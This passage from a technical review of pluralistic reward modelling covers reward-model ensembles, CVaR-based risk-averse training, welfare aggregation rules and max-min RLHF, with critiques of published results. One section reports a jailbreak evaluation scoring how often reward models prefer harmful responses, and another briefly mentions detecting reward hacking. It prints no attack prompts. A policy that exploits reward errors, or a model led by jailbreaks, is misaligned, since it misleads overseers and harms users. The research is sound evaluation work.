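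The order of the responses matters even more if it is unbalanced. If the majority's choice always came first and the first model got every pair right, every target in step 4 would be zero or negative, and the second model would learn to contradict the majority on every pair. Shuffling the order prevents this. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the labels in MultiPref favour the second response by 1.78 to 1, so the order could influence what the later models learn unless the training program balances it.

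### Results on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues trained sets of up to eight reward models from Llama-3-8B on four datasets. Two of the datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also appear in the experiments on variance and on mixtures. The third, Reddit TL;DR, contains pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and the experiment used only the small part with at least two votes per pair. In the fourth, PersonalLLM, the annotators are ten existing reward models that scored the responses, rather than people.

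| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Average share choosing the majority response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63 percent |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74 percent |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76 percent |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84 percent |

(HelpSteer2 has about 11,000 prompts with two responses each, so the figure of 21,000 may count each pair twice.)

They compared each set with the best possible single deterministic reward function, which predicts that every annotator will choose the majority response. Its squared error on a pair is the square of the minority's share. No real single reward model could match this benchmark, because the benchmark uses the annotators' actual votes to identify the majority response. But on all four datasets, sets of only two to four models had a lower error on prompts held out from training. The improvement levelled off at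 around six models.

The MultiPref figure of 63 percent is suspiciously low. If four annotators each tossed a coin, the more popular response would get 69 percent of the votes on average, and its share would be higher with fewer annotators. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that MultiPref's annotators agree more often than chance would predict, with a score of 0.268 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

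Ties are the likely explanation. Halpern and colleagues excluded ties, and *ResponseRank* (2025) found that about 26 percent of the annotations in its filtered copy of MultiPref are ties. Excluding them should leave many pairs with three votes or fewer, and so with shares such as two thirds. But Halpern and colleagues report an average of four votes per pair and only shares that are multiples of a quarter. The ties may therefore have stayed in the total number of votes, where each would count as a vote against the preferred response. That would make MultiPref look more divided than it is and the single-function benchmark easier to beat.

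### A reward function and its exact reverse

A set of reward functions can have a lower error even if some of its members represent nobody. For example, a set could contain the majority's reward function on HelpSteer2, weighted 0.74, and its exact reverse, weighted 0.26. The reverse always prefers the response that the majority rejects, so the set predicts that 74 percent of annotators will choose the majority response on every pair. This prediction is right on average, and its squared error is lower than the benchmark's by 0.26², or 0.07. But the reverse function represents nobody, because it prefers false answers to true ones and muddled replies to clear ones whenever most people prefer the opposite.

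An even cruder set also does well. It consists of any reward function and its reverse, each with a weight of one half, so it predicts 50 percent for every pair and contains no information about anyone's preferences. If q is the minority's share on a pair, the set's squared error is (½ − q)², compared with q² for the best single function. The set therefore has a lower average squared error whenever the mean of q is above 25 percent.

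The table applies both calculations, which are not in the paper, to the averages reported for the four datasets. Positive numbers mean a lower error than the best single deterministic function.

| Dataset | Gain from the majority function and its reverse | Gain from any function and its reverse, at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 0.06 | −0.01 |
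| Reddit TL;DR | 0.03 | −0.09 |

The majority function and its reverse would beat the benchmark on every dataset, and an uninformative set would beat it comfortably on MultiPref and narrowly on HelpSteer2. The first column has the same unrealistic advantage as the benchmark, because both use the majority's choice for each held-out pair. A realistic version of the baseline would train one reward model, reverse it and choose the best weights on the training data. This would take very little compute, but the preprint doesn't include it, so we can't tell how much of the reported improvement exceeds what this baseline would achieve.

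Another useful comparison would be with a single model that predicts the share directly. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives a probability for each pair, and *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains a language model to judge pairs of responses with probabilities that match the distribution of preferences. The paper used labels from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because most existing datasets have too few votes per pair for reliable estimates. Halpern and colleagues treat a single reward function as predicting a share of either 0 or 1, because a policy trained on it with a weak penalty would nearly always give the majority's answer. That is a fair reason to want a set of policies, but it doesn't show whether a set predicts shares better than one model that outputs probabilities.

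### Whether the models differ in a useful way

To check that the reward models were not near-copies of one another, Halpern and colleagues generated 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts and had every model rank them. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly reversed ones.

| Dataset | Lowest correlation between two models | Highest |
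|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | −0.33 | 0.69 |
| HelpSteer2 | −0.06 | 0.43 |
| PersonalLLM | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The models clearly differ, and they differ least on Reddit TL;DR, where the annotators agreed most. But a reward function and its reverse would have a correlation of −1, the best possible score on this test. Poorly trained models would also look diverse, because random errors lower the correlation. Too much diversity is as much a fault as too little, because two members of a well-calibrated set, drawn by weight, should disagree about as often as two annotators do.

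On HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR, the first two models are positively correlated (between 0.24 and 0.41), so the second is not simply the reverse of the first. The correlations on MultiPref are harder to interpret. Its second model is negatively correlated with six of the other seven, although its correlation with the first is only −0.07. This second model could reflect a real minority view or mainly offset the errors of the others.

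Halpern and colleagues also chose a few prompts to illustrate differences between the first five models, and they list the response that each model ranked highest. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, all five models ranked a cautious answer highest. One answer emphasised spiritual guidance, another discussed how the Bible differs from a history book, and a third was one short sentence. The first and fifth models ranked the same answer highest for a question about which sport is the most difficult. These examples show differences in length, tone and emphasis, but little that resembles a conflict of values.

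### How much the pruning guarantee excludes

The theorem about outliers might seem to rule out reversed reward functions. How much it rules out depends on how divided people are.

A reward function must rank one response in each pair above the other. Its disagreement score is lowest when it always matches the majority of annotators, so Φ_min is at least the average minority share (0.37 on MultiPref and 0.16 on Reddit TL;DR). The score can't exceed the average majority share, reached by always matching the minority, so it can't reach 1 on these datasets.

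A threshold above that maximum excludes nothing. The next table, also not from the paper, gives the largest multiplier b that keeps the threshold within the possible range, and the weight that outliers can still have under the theorem at that value of b. It assumes perfect calibration (ε = 0), which favours the theorem.

| Dataset | Lowest possible disagreement | Highest possible disagreement | Largest useful b | Weight outliers may hold |
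|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.7 | no limit, as b must be at least 2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 2.8 | 54 percent |
| PersonalLLM | 0.24 | 0.76 | 3.2 | 46 percent |
| Reddit TL;DR | 0.16 | 0.84 | 5.3 | 24 percent |

The theorem excludes nothing on MultiPref, although the true minority share would be smaller if ties inflated the measured one. On the other datasets, its limit on the outliers' weight is higher than the weight an exact reverse of the majority would need. Imperfect calibration weakens the theorem further. With an ε of 0.01, the limit for Reddit TL;DR rises from 24 to 54 percent.

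Pruning can also undo much of the benefit of using a set. At the multiplier in the last row, the theorem allows the pruned set's error to be as high as 0.24², or about 0.055. Given the average minority share, the best single function's error on Reddit TL;DR must be between 0.026 and 0.08, so the pruned set might be no better calibrated than the best single function. A program that removes the members furthest from the rest can also remove a real minority's reward function as easily as a meaningless one.

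The guarantee would be much stronger for a population that mostly agrees. If the average minority share were 2 percent and calibration were perfect, functions with more than ten times the minimum disagreement could hold at most 11 percent of the weight. However, a representative set is most useful where people are divided, and the theorem guarantees little in that case.

### Rankings and contested questions

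Halpern and colleagues note that calibration on pairs does not extend to choices among more than two responses. A set can match the share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair and still misstate how many would rank a given response first among five. Pairwise votes alone don't contain enough information to fix this, so annotators would have to rank several responses or pick the best of a group. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) extends calibration to rankings and tests reward models on prompts with four responses each. Those prompts come from a benchmark that marks which response is correct, so the test measures whether a model's confidence is justified rather than whether it reflects the views of a divided population.

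Halpern and colleagues also warn that matching public opinion may be the wrong goal for highly contested or sensitive questions. A chatbot should not necessarily take one side of a bitter dispute 30 percent of the time just because 30 percent of people prefer that answer. They think a neutral reply, or a refusal if necessary, is often safer. They add that too many refusals make a system less useful, and that a reply that looks neutral can still favour one side by how it frames the question.

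## Using the set to measure and limit risk

A policy that does well on average can still do great harm under one of the reward functions in a set. To find such harm, a developer can run the policy, record a sample of what it does, and calculate the sample's average reward under each function. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) point out in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that the extra functions take more computing time but no new data, because the developer can reuse the same sample for all of them.

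### VaR and CVaR

Two common measures summarise the low end of such a list. Value at risk (VaR) is a chosen low quantile, such as the 10th percentile. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the lowest values, up to a chosen fraction of the list. If the reward functions have weights, that fraction is a share of their total weight.

Suppose a set contains ten equally weighted reward functions. Policy A has a value of 1 under nine of them and −5 under the tenth. Policy B has a value of 0.3 under all ten.

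| | Nine functions | Tenth function | Mean | 20 percent VaR | 20 percent CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | −5 | 0.4 | 1 | −2 |
| Policy B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The mean and VaR both favour A. VaR here is the 20 percent quantile, which is 1 because only a tenth of the weight lies below 1. It therefore misses the harm, and would still be 1 if the lowest value were −5,000 instead of −5. CVaR averages the two lowest values, −5 and 1, and favours B. It would favour B for any fraction of the lowest values up to about 86 percent.

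Javed and colleagues add that finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, and that VaR is not a coherent risk measure. A coherent measure meets a set of formal conditions, one of which is that the combined risk of two things never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. CVaR meets these conditions.

A familiar definition of CVaR, the average of all values at or below the VaR, fails for a small set. Policy A's VaR is 1, and all ten of its values are at or below 1, so this definition would give 0.4. Javed and colleagues use a formula that works for any list. If vᵢ is the policy's value under function i, pᵢ is the function's weight and q is the chosen fraction, then

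CVaR = the maximum over σ of [σ − (1/q) Σ pᵢ max(0, σ − vᵢ)].

The best σ is roughly the VaR. For policy A it is 1. Only the tenth function falls short of that, by 6, so the CVaR is 1 − 5 × 0.1 × 6 = −2. (Papers label the fraction differently. In Javed and colleagues' notation, a risk level of 0.95 refers to the worst 5 percent.)

### The scale and level of each function

CVaR combines values from different reward functions, so it depends on the units of each. Suppose the developer divides every reward under the tenth function by ten. The function still ranks the options in the same order, but A's value under it is now −0.5 and B's is 0.03.

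| | 20 percent CVaR, original scale | 20 percent CVaR, tenth function divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | −2 | 0.25 |
| Policy B | 0.3 | 0.165 |

The choice flips to A, although nobody's preferences have changed. Multiplying the tenth function by any positive number below about 0.13 has the same effect.

The level of a reward function, meaning where its zero is set, matters as much as its scale because it can determine whether risk aversion helps a minority. In the college-aid example, aid information is worth 10 to the low-income fifth of students and 0 to the rest, while other content is worth 0 to that fifth and 1 to the rest. The 50 percent CVaR is 0 for aid information and 0.6 for other content, so a risk-averse developer would leave the aid information out. If we subtract 10 from both of the low-income students' values, missing the information counts as a loss of 10. Their preference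 is unchanged, but the CVaR of other content falls to −3.4 while that of aid information stays at 0, so the same developer would include the aid information.

Comparisons cannot determine a reward function's level, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences in reward. They can provide some evidence about its scale. Suppose the original tenth function scores response B 5.3 higher than response A. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that people with these values choose B 99.5 percent of the time. After the function is divided by ten, the difference is 0.53 and the prediction is 63 percent. A record of those people's choices could therefore distinguish the two scales, but only by showing how consistently they choose, and people can be perfectly consistent about something that hardly matters to them. Some methods don't use even this evidence. Pairwise calibration depends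 only on the order in which each function ranks two responses, so a set stays exactly as well calibrated after the division.

Researchers therefore have to impose a scale or a level, and they do so in different ways:

- B-REX gives every list of weights a length of 1. The effect depends on the features. A function that cares about only one of 64 features has a weight of 1 on it, while a function that cares equally about all 64 has a weight of 0.125 on each. If two responses differ in a single feature, the second function's rewards differ by only an eighth as much. A factor of an eighth would be enough to flip the choice between A and B.
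- Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues subtract the median reward over all the training responses before they compare low percentiles. This fixes the level but leaves the scale alone. Their stated reason is that neither shifting nor rescaling the rewards affects the likelihood of the rankings, which would be a reason to fix both.
- Javed and colleagues offer the option of subtracting the value of an expert's policy under the same function. Zero then means "as good as the expert", which is easy to interpret, but the scale again stays open.
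- Poddar and colleagues' use of Borda counts puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1. With only A and B to compare, A would get 1 under nine functions and 0 under the tenth, and B the reverse. The 20 percent CVaR would be 0.5 for A and 0 for B. The size of the harm to the tenth group no longer counts at all.

Each of these implies a judgment about how one person's loss compares with another's. A developer can at least check how much a function's scale would have to change to change the decision. In the example, B remains the better choice by CVaR unless the tenth function's rewards are overstated by a factor of more than about 7.5.

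### Training a policy on its worst cases

A developer can also train a policy to have a good CVaR in the first place. Brown, Niekum and Petrik proposed a method for this in 2020, Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (BROIL). It looks for the policy that maximises

λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR,

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the developer chooses. At λ = 1 only the mean counts, and at λ = 0 only the worst cases do. BROIL solves this as a linear program, which requires a limited number of states and actions and full knowledge of how actions change the state.

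Javed and colleagues removed these restrictions with PG-BROIL, which uses a policy gradient, a standard technique that makes actions more likely if they lead to higher reward than expected. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Estimate its value vᵢ under each reward function.
3. Find the best σ in the CVaR formula. The best one is always equal to one of the values vᵢ, so the program only has to try each of them.
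4. Update the policy, giving reward function i the weight pᵢ × (λ + (1 − λ)/q) if vᵢ is at or below σ, and pᵢ × λ otherwise.

With ten equally weighted functions, λ = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the two functions under which the policy does worst get a weight of 0.3 each, and the other eight get 0.05 each. Those two make up 60 percent of the weight in the update. As the policy improves under them, it may come to do worst under other functions, which then get the extra weight.

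The rule in step 4 can weight functions wrongly in a small set because it gives the full extra weight to a function whose value equals σ, even if only part of that function's weight belongs in the worst fraction. For policy A, nine functions tie at σ = 1, so all ten get the same weight and the update follows the mean. Such ties are unlikely among thousands of sampled functions, but a set of two has the same problem without ties. Suppose two functions have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the policy does worse under the one weighted 0.2, and the developer wants the worst 30 percent. That function accounts for 20 of the 30 points, so it should get two thirds of the extra weight, but the published rule gives it one fifth. Counting only the part of the other function's weight that falls within the worst 30 percent would correct this.

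Javed and colleagues first tested PG-BROIL with a known distribution of rewards. In one task, a simulated robot could reach its goal faster by crossing gray areas of uncertain value. A gray area was worth 50 with 40 percent probability, 40 with 30 percent, 0 with 20 percent, −40 with 5 percent and −500 with 5 percent. The mean is 5, but the worst tenth averages −270. With a high λ the robot went straight through the gray areas, at λ = 0.45 it partly avoided them, and with a low λ it took the longer route around them. Training became unstable near λ = 0, probably because reward functions abruptly enter and leave the worst fraction. The policy trained at λ = 0 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2.

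Further tests used B-REX to sample reward functions from a few comparisons. In one, a robot had to collect rubbish while staying out of a forbidden border area, with three comparisons to learn from. In another, a robot arm had five comparisons and had to reach a target without entering an area that none of its demonstrations had entered.

| Task and measure | One fitted reward | Mean of B-REX samples | PG-BROIL |
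|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish collected | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Steps in forbidden area | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Arm: steps at target | 16.8 | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Arm: steps in unknown area | 28.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 |

The rubbish task shows how a spread of reward functions can help. Three comparisons could not distinguish the value of collecting rubbish from the value of staying in the permitted area. The average of the samples gave both about the same weight, so the robot could earn reward without collecting much. But many individual samples gave the permitted area a negative weight, so a policy that also had to do well under those samples had to collect rubbish. The arm's samples gave the unknown area values from −1 to +1. Their average was positive, so the policy trained on that average often entered the area.

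In a third task, the Atari game *Boxing*, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and none of the five other methods scored more than 1.7. These margins are large, but Javed and colleagues report results at the best λ for the rubbish and boxing tasks, which gave PG-BROIL an advantage over methods without such a setting. The reward functions were also very simple, with two or three features chosen by hand.

### Wrong for everyone or bad for some

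Each test that used learning from comparisons had one correct goal, and the sampled reward functions were guesses about it. In a representative set, the functions stand for different people, so the same list of values reflects differences between people rather than uncertainty about one goal.

Policy A has a CVaR of −2 whether the ten functions are equally plausible guesses about a goal that everyone shares or the values of ten groups of equal size. In the first case, there is a 10 percent chance that A is bad for everyone. More comparisons could rule out wrong guesses and might show that A is fine. In the second case, A is certain to be bad for a tenth of the people. More comparisons would only confirm that this group exists, and the developer would still have to decide whether its loss is acceptable.

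In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) apply CVaR to a posterior over the ways an environment might respond to actions, with the rewards known. They prove that, with enough data, the risk-averse estimate of a policy's value tends to lie below the true value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations.

This is desirable when the risk comes from ignorance, but concern for a minority should not fade in the same way. With B-REX it does, because its samples stop reflecting the minority's preferences as votes accumulate. After 1,000 votes split 60 to 40, even a CVaR over the worst 1 percent of samples does not account for what 40 percent of people want.

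B-REX's performance bounds also concern ignorance of the true reward. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues describe using its samples to set high-confidence bounds on a policy's performance and to detect reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in a learned reward. If the posterior is correct, there is a 95 percent chance that the policy's true value is at least the 5th percentile of its values under the posterior. Estimating that percentile from a finite sample adds some error. With 59 independent samples, there is a 95 percent chance that the lowest value among them is no higher than the true 5th percentile, because 1 − 0.95^59 is about 0.95. B-REX needs more samples than this because successive steps of its random walk are not independent.

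Such a bound would guarantee that 95 percent of people get at least this much only if the weights in the set were shares of the population, and posterior probabilities are not. The sets built by Halpern and colleagues come closer, because their weights match the shares of annotators on each comparison. But CVaR is especially sensitive to reward functions that represent nobody, such as the exact reverse of the majority's reward function, which had 26 percent of the weight in the two-function set for HelpSteer2. If a policy pleases the majority, its worst 20 percent consists entirely of the reverse function, so training on that CVaR would push the policy towards responses that most people reject. The mean would give the reverse function only its 26 percent weight.

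### Risk-averse language models

Researchers have begun to train language models with CVaR, but so far mainly to avoid a model's own worst answers. Chaudhary and colleagues introduced this approach, called risk-averse RLHF, in 2024. For each prompt, their method samples several responses from the policy, scores them with a single reward model, and trains the policy on the worst fraction of them.

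The developer has to fix that fraction before training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train one policy that takes the fraction as an input, so that a user could choose a small one for medical advice and a large one for casual conversation. A second network predicts the threshold σ for each prompt and fraction. They report that, in tests on models with up to eight billion parameters, this policy performed about as well as policies trained separately for each fraction. Setting the fraction through the model's parameters worked more reliably than writing it into the prompt.

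The protection covers only answers that the reward model itself scores badly. In the college-aid example, the fitted reward is 1.39 for other content and 0 for aid information, so a policy that always gives other content scores 1.39 even on the worst tenth of its answers. Yet a fifth of the students never see the information they need. PG-BROIL could detect this if the set contained a suitable reward function for those students, because it first computes the policy's average reward under each reward function and then focuses on the lowest averages.

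The worst cases can also be prompts. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) compares language models trained for average performance with models trained using CVaR or entropic risk, a related measure. The risk-averse models' advantage in win rates grew as the comparison narrowed to their worst results. However, the narrowest comparison used only 12 or 13 cases, the worst eighth of 100 samples.

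### The jailbreak test

Researchers have tested low quantiles with both DPL and POPL on a language-model reward model, using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot give a harmful answer that it should refuse. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected 187 pairs of responses to such prompts, one safe and one harmful in each pair. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. They also measured helpfulness accuracy, the share of ordinary comparisons in which the model prefers the response that annotators found more helpful.

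All the reward models used Llama-2-7b and were trained on HH-RLHF, the dataset with separate instructions for helpfulness and harmlessness. A model trained only on helpfulness labels had a jailbreak rate of 52.4 percent, because harmful answers are often labeled more helpful than refusals. A model trained only on harmlessness labels had a jailbreak rate of 3.7 percent, but its helpfulness accuracy was 49.5 percent, no better than guessing. The table shows the models trained on both kinds of labels.

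| Reward model | Jailbreak rate, mean score | Jailbreak rate, low quantile | Helpfulness accuracy, mean score | Helpfulness accuracy, low quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 25.1 percent | – | 68.2 percent | – |
| DPL, mean and variance | 30.5 percent | 20.3 percent | 68.4 percent | 66.4 percent |
| DPL, categorical | 32.1 percent | 13.4 percent | 66.2 percent | 66.2 percent |
| B-REX | 28.3 percent | 27.8 percent | 67.5 percent | 50.4 percent |
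| POPL | 17.6 percent | 15.0 percent | 66.1 percent | 65.7 percent |

The low quantile helped DPL most. A harmful answer tends to score well under one instruction and badly under the other, so DPL gives it a wide distribution whose lower tail falls below that of the safe answer. With the categorical form of DPL, the harmful answer won in 25 pairs, down from 60, and helpfulness accuracy did not drop.

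POPL improved less, from 33 pairs with its mean score to 28 with the risk-averse score. The single reward model failed on 47, so most of POPL's advantage came from averaging over its set, not from risk aversion. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues describe POPL as competitive with categorical DPL, and the difference between POPL's 28 pairs and DPL's 25 is too small to separate them. But the POPL and B-REX results use the 10th percentile, while the DPL figures are identical to those that Siththaranjan and colleagues obtained with the 1st percentile. A fair comparison would use the same quantile for all the methods.

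For B-REX, using the 10th percentile saved only one pair and reduced helpfulness accuracy to chance. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley-Terry likelihood, which does not accommodate conflicting preferences. Whatever the cause, the spread of the samples cannot have reflected the conflict between the two instructions, because the low percentile would then have made harmful answers less attractive.

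The test measures only how reward models score existing responses, since neither team trained a chatbot on the low quantiles. Its hidden context was a pair of labelling instructions, not two populations with different values. Each instruction applied to a large part of the data, so a 10th percentile could easily reflect both, but it could miss a group of 5 percent entirely, just as VaR missed the tenth function. It was also clear in advance which response in each pair was wrong. When two groups want opposite things, a low quantile penalises whatever either of them dislikes, and there is no agreed answer to count errors against.

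## Using the set to decide fairly between groups

When groups want opposite things, a developer needs a rule for turning their reward functions into a decision. The main candidate rules can give different decisions for the same reward functions.

### One table, four rules

Suppose a set contains three reward functions, each representing one group, and the developer can train one of three policies. The values below are invented. They share one scale, on which zero means "worth nothing", so the example leaves out the problem of levels and scales.

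| | Large group (60 percent) | Middle group (30 percent) | Small group (10 percent) | Weighted average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 10 | 4 | 1 | **7.3** | 6.0 | 1 |
| Policy Y | 7 | 7 | 3 | 6.6 | **6.4** | 3 |
| Policy Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | **4** |
| Sampling X, Y and Z 60/30/10 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 1.9 |

The weighted average chooses X, the geometric mean chooses Y, and the max-min rule, which depends only on how the worst-off group fares, chooses Z. A proportional rule can use all three, applying each group's favourite policy in proportion to that group's share of the population.

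The weighted average counts a point of value equally, whoever receives it. Someone who wanted the best expected result without knowing which group they would belong to would choose it. It is also easy to train on, because a weighted sum of reward functions is also a reward function. But it lets gains to many people outweigh a serious loss to a few. Here it picks X, which leaves the small group with almost nothing. A defender can reply that a serious loss should appear as a large number. If the small group lost more than 9 points under X compared with Y, instead of 2, the average would switch to Y. This works only if the reward functions record how much people care, which comparisons do not reliably show. The result also depends on the weights, since Y beats X by 5.7 to 5.0 if each group counts equally.

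The max-min rule stops a majority from outvoting a smaller group, however small, but it can impose large losses on everyone else. Choosing Z over Y takes 3 points from each person in the two larger groups to give the small group 1 more point, and the rule would make the same choice if the small group were one user in a million. One argument for the rule is that the people who lose still have 4 points under Z, which is more than the small group would have under Y.

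### Power means

Power means form a continuous range between these two rules. If vᵢ is a policy's value to group i and wᵢ is the group's weight, the power mean is

(Σ wᵢ vᵢ^p)^(1/p).

At p = 1, the formula is the weighted average. As p falls, low values count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean (also called Nash welfare) as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches −∞. In the example, X wins when p is above about 0.3, Y wins when p is between about −8 and 0.3, and Z wins when p is below about −8.

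*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) uses the version with equal weights. It cites results that power means are the only rules that meet several reasonable conditions, including that raising anyone's value never lowers the score and that the result does not depend on which person is which. But these conditions do not determine p, and moving p from 0.35 to 0.25 is enough to replace X with Y. Shapira and colleagues suggest learning the rule from past decisions, which would give a definite answer but would also carry over any unfairness in those decisions.

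Power means also need positive values and a meaningful zero, which learned rewards lack. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a related family that does not:

(1/α) log((1/N) Σ exp(α rᵢ)),

where rᵢ is person i's reward and N is the number of people. It runs from the minimum (α → −∞) through the average (α = 0) to the maximum (α → ∞). Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards does not change which option wins, but multiplying them all by the same number can. Power means have the opposite property.

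Neither property is enough if each group's reward function has its own arbitrary level and scale. Within the two families, only the average is unaffected when each function shifts by a different constant, and only the geometric mean is unaffected when each is multiplied by a different factor. Nash's bargaining rule, which Park and colleagues also discuss, handles both changes by subtracting each group's lowest value before multiplying the values. It chooses Y in the example because X and Z each give at least one group its lowest value and so score zero. However, each group's zero point depends on its worst option, so adding a terrible policy that nobody would choose could change the result.

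### Proportional rules

Sampling a policy from the groups' favourites, with probabilities proportional to group size, prevents a majority from excluding a group and a small group from dictating the outcome. This method needs only each group's favourite policy, so differences in scale between the groups' reward functions do not matter.

Its weakness is that it overlooks compromises. In the example, the small group gets 1.9 on average and the middle group gets 4.9, but always using Y would give them 3 and 7. Sometimes every group does worse than it would under a compromise. Suppose two equal groups each have a favourite policy worth 10 to them and 0 to the other group, while a compromise is worth 8 to both. Sampling the two favourites gives each group an average of 5.

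One remedy is to choose the mixture of policies that gives the highest geometric mean of the groups' average values. If the compromise policy exists, this mixture always uses it. Otherwise, it uses each group's favourite policy in proportion to the group's size. In the three-group example, it would use X about 29 percent of the time and Y the rest, giving the groups average values of 7.9, 6.1 and 2.4.

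A mixture that looks fair on average can still be unfair on each occasion. With the two equal groups, both average 5, but every answer is worthless to one of them. Kim and colleagues distinguish between applying a welfare rule to long-run averages and applying it to the result of each run before averaging. Using long-run averages makes sense when the same people use a system many times, while applying the rule to each run is better for a decision that happens once.

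Another possibility is to make the jury proportional. Jurors are the annotators whose reward models vote on the system's answers, and Freedman suggests that their selection could satisfy justified representation, which guarantees a voice to sufficiently large groups. But a proportional jury may not produce proportional results. If jurors represented the three groups 60/30/10 and voted by instant runoff, X would win every time because a majority ranks it first. In Freedman's simulations, both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule can substantially change the outcome.

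### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues put the max-min rule into practice in MaxMin-RLHF, published in 2024. After fitting a reward model for each group by expectation-maximisation, the program repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the current policy's average reward under each group's model.
2. Find the group with the lowest average.
3. Update the policy using only that group's reward model, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model.

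If the worst-off group changes between rounds, the next update favours the new one. The procedure resembles training on CVaR with a worst fraction that contains only one reward function.

The first test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. In the training data, 80 percent of the comparisons favoured positive reviews and 20 percent favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF made the reviews positive but longer than the minority wanted, while max-min training made them positive and short. This conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both.

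A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and the three pairs of GPT-4-simulated groups from the clustering test. GPT-4 also judged, from each group's point of view, how often each trained model's answers beat the original Tulu2-7B's. In the last column, group A had ten times as many annotators as group B.

| Pair | Group | Max-min | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
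|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | A | 57.5 percent | 56.0 percent | 55.1 percent |
| P1 | B | 60.0 percent | 52.0 percent | 45.1 percent |
| P2 | A | 54.5 percent | 53.7 percent | 54.0 percent |
| P2 | B | 56.0 percent | 54.0 percent | 46.0 percent |
| P3 | A | 57.8 percent | 55.9 percent | 56.0 percent |
| P3 | B | 55.6 percent | 52.6 percent | 45.0 percent |

Ordinary RLHF did poorly for group B when B was a small minority, while max-min training did well for both groups. But the max-min reward models appear to have learned from equal groups, so the experiment does not show how max-min training performs when B is also a small minority in its training data. The fairer comparison is with the equal-groups column, where the gains range from 0.8 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

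### When the worst-off group has little data

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (*SharedRep-RLHF*, 2025; published by the AAAI conference on AI in March 2026) found that the minority had to supply roughly 20 percent of the data before MaxMin-RLHF served it about as well as the majority. With less data, the minority's reward model was inaccurate, and this model guided the training whenever the minority was worst off.

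Their alternative relies on values the groups share. It has the same structure as LoRe, but for groups instead of individuals. A shared layer, trained on everyone's comparisons, turns each answer into K scores, so a small group's data only has to determine K weights. The developer must know which group each annotator belongs to, or work it out by clustering. Policy training again follows the max-min rule, with a deduction for uncertainty in the rewards.

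Mukherjee and colleagues give a guarantee that cannot be right as stated. They claim that the error in every group's reward function shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons in the whole dataset. With separate models, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√Nᵤ, where Nᵤ is the group's own number of comparisons. For a group that supplied 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the new bound would be about ten times smaller. But if a group had made only one comparison, a million comparisons by other people could be enough to learn the shared layer perfectly, but not to determine that group's weights. The proof wrongly treats one group's error as if it had been measured on everyone's comparisons.

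Park and colleagues prove a more plausible result for individual reward functions with a shared layer. One part of their bound shrinks as the whole dataset grows, and another shrinks only as the person's own comparisons increase. Sharing the layer helps because the second part depends on the few weights specific to that person.

Mukherjee and colleagues also have a result on how much data it takes to identify the worst-off group. It relies on the claim that the worst-off group is always the one whose ideal policy, under the usual penalty, is most spread out over different answers. This claim is false in general, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal policy. Max-min training has the same problem, because comparisons do not determine that constant.

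The experiments compare the two methods. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority mostly wanted positive ones but also valued brevity. In the mathematics task, based on the GSM8K school problems, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted elaborate, step-by-step ones. The table gives the minority's average score, with the last column for a max-min policy trained on the true scores.

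| Task | Minority share | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF | True scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1 percent | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.808 |
| Film reviews | 20 percent | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.808 |
| Mathematics | 1 percent | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.415 |
| Mathematics | 5 percent | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.415 |
| Mathematics | 10 percent | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.415 |
| Mathematics | 15 percent | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.415 |
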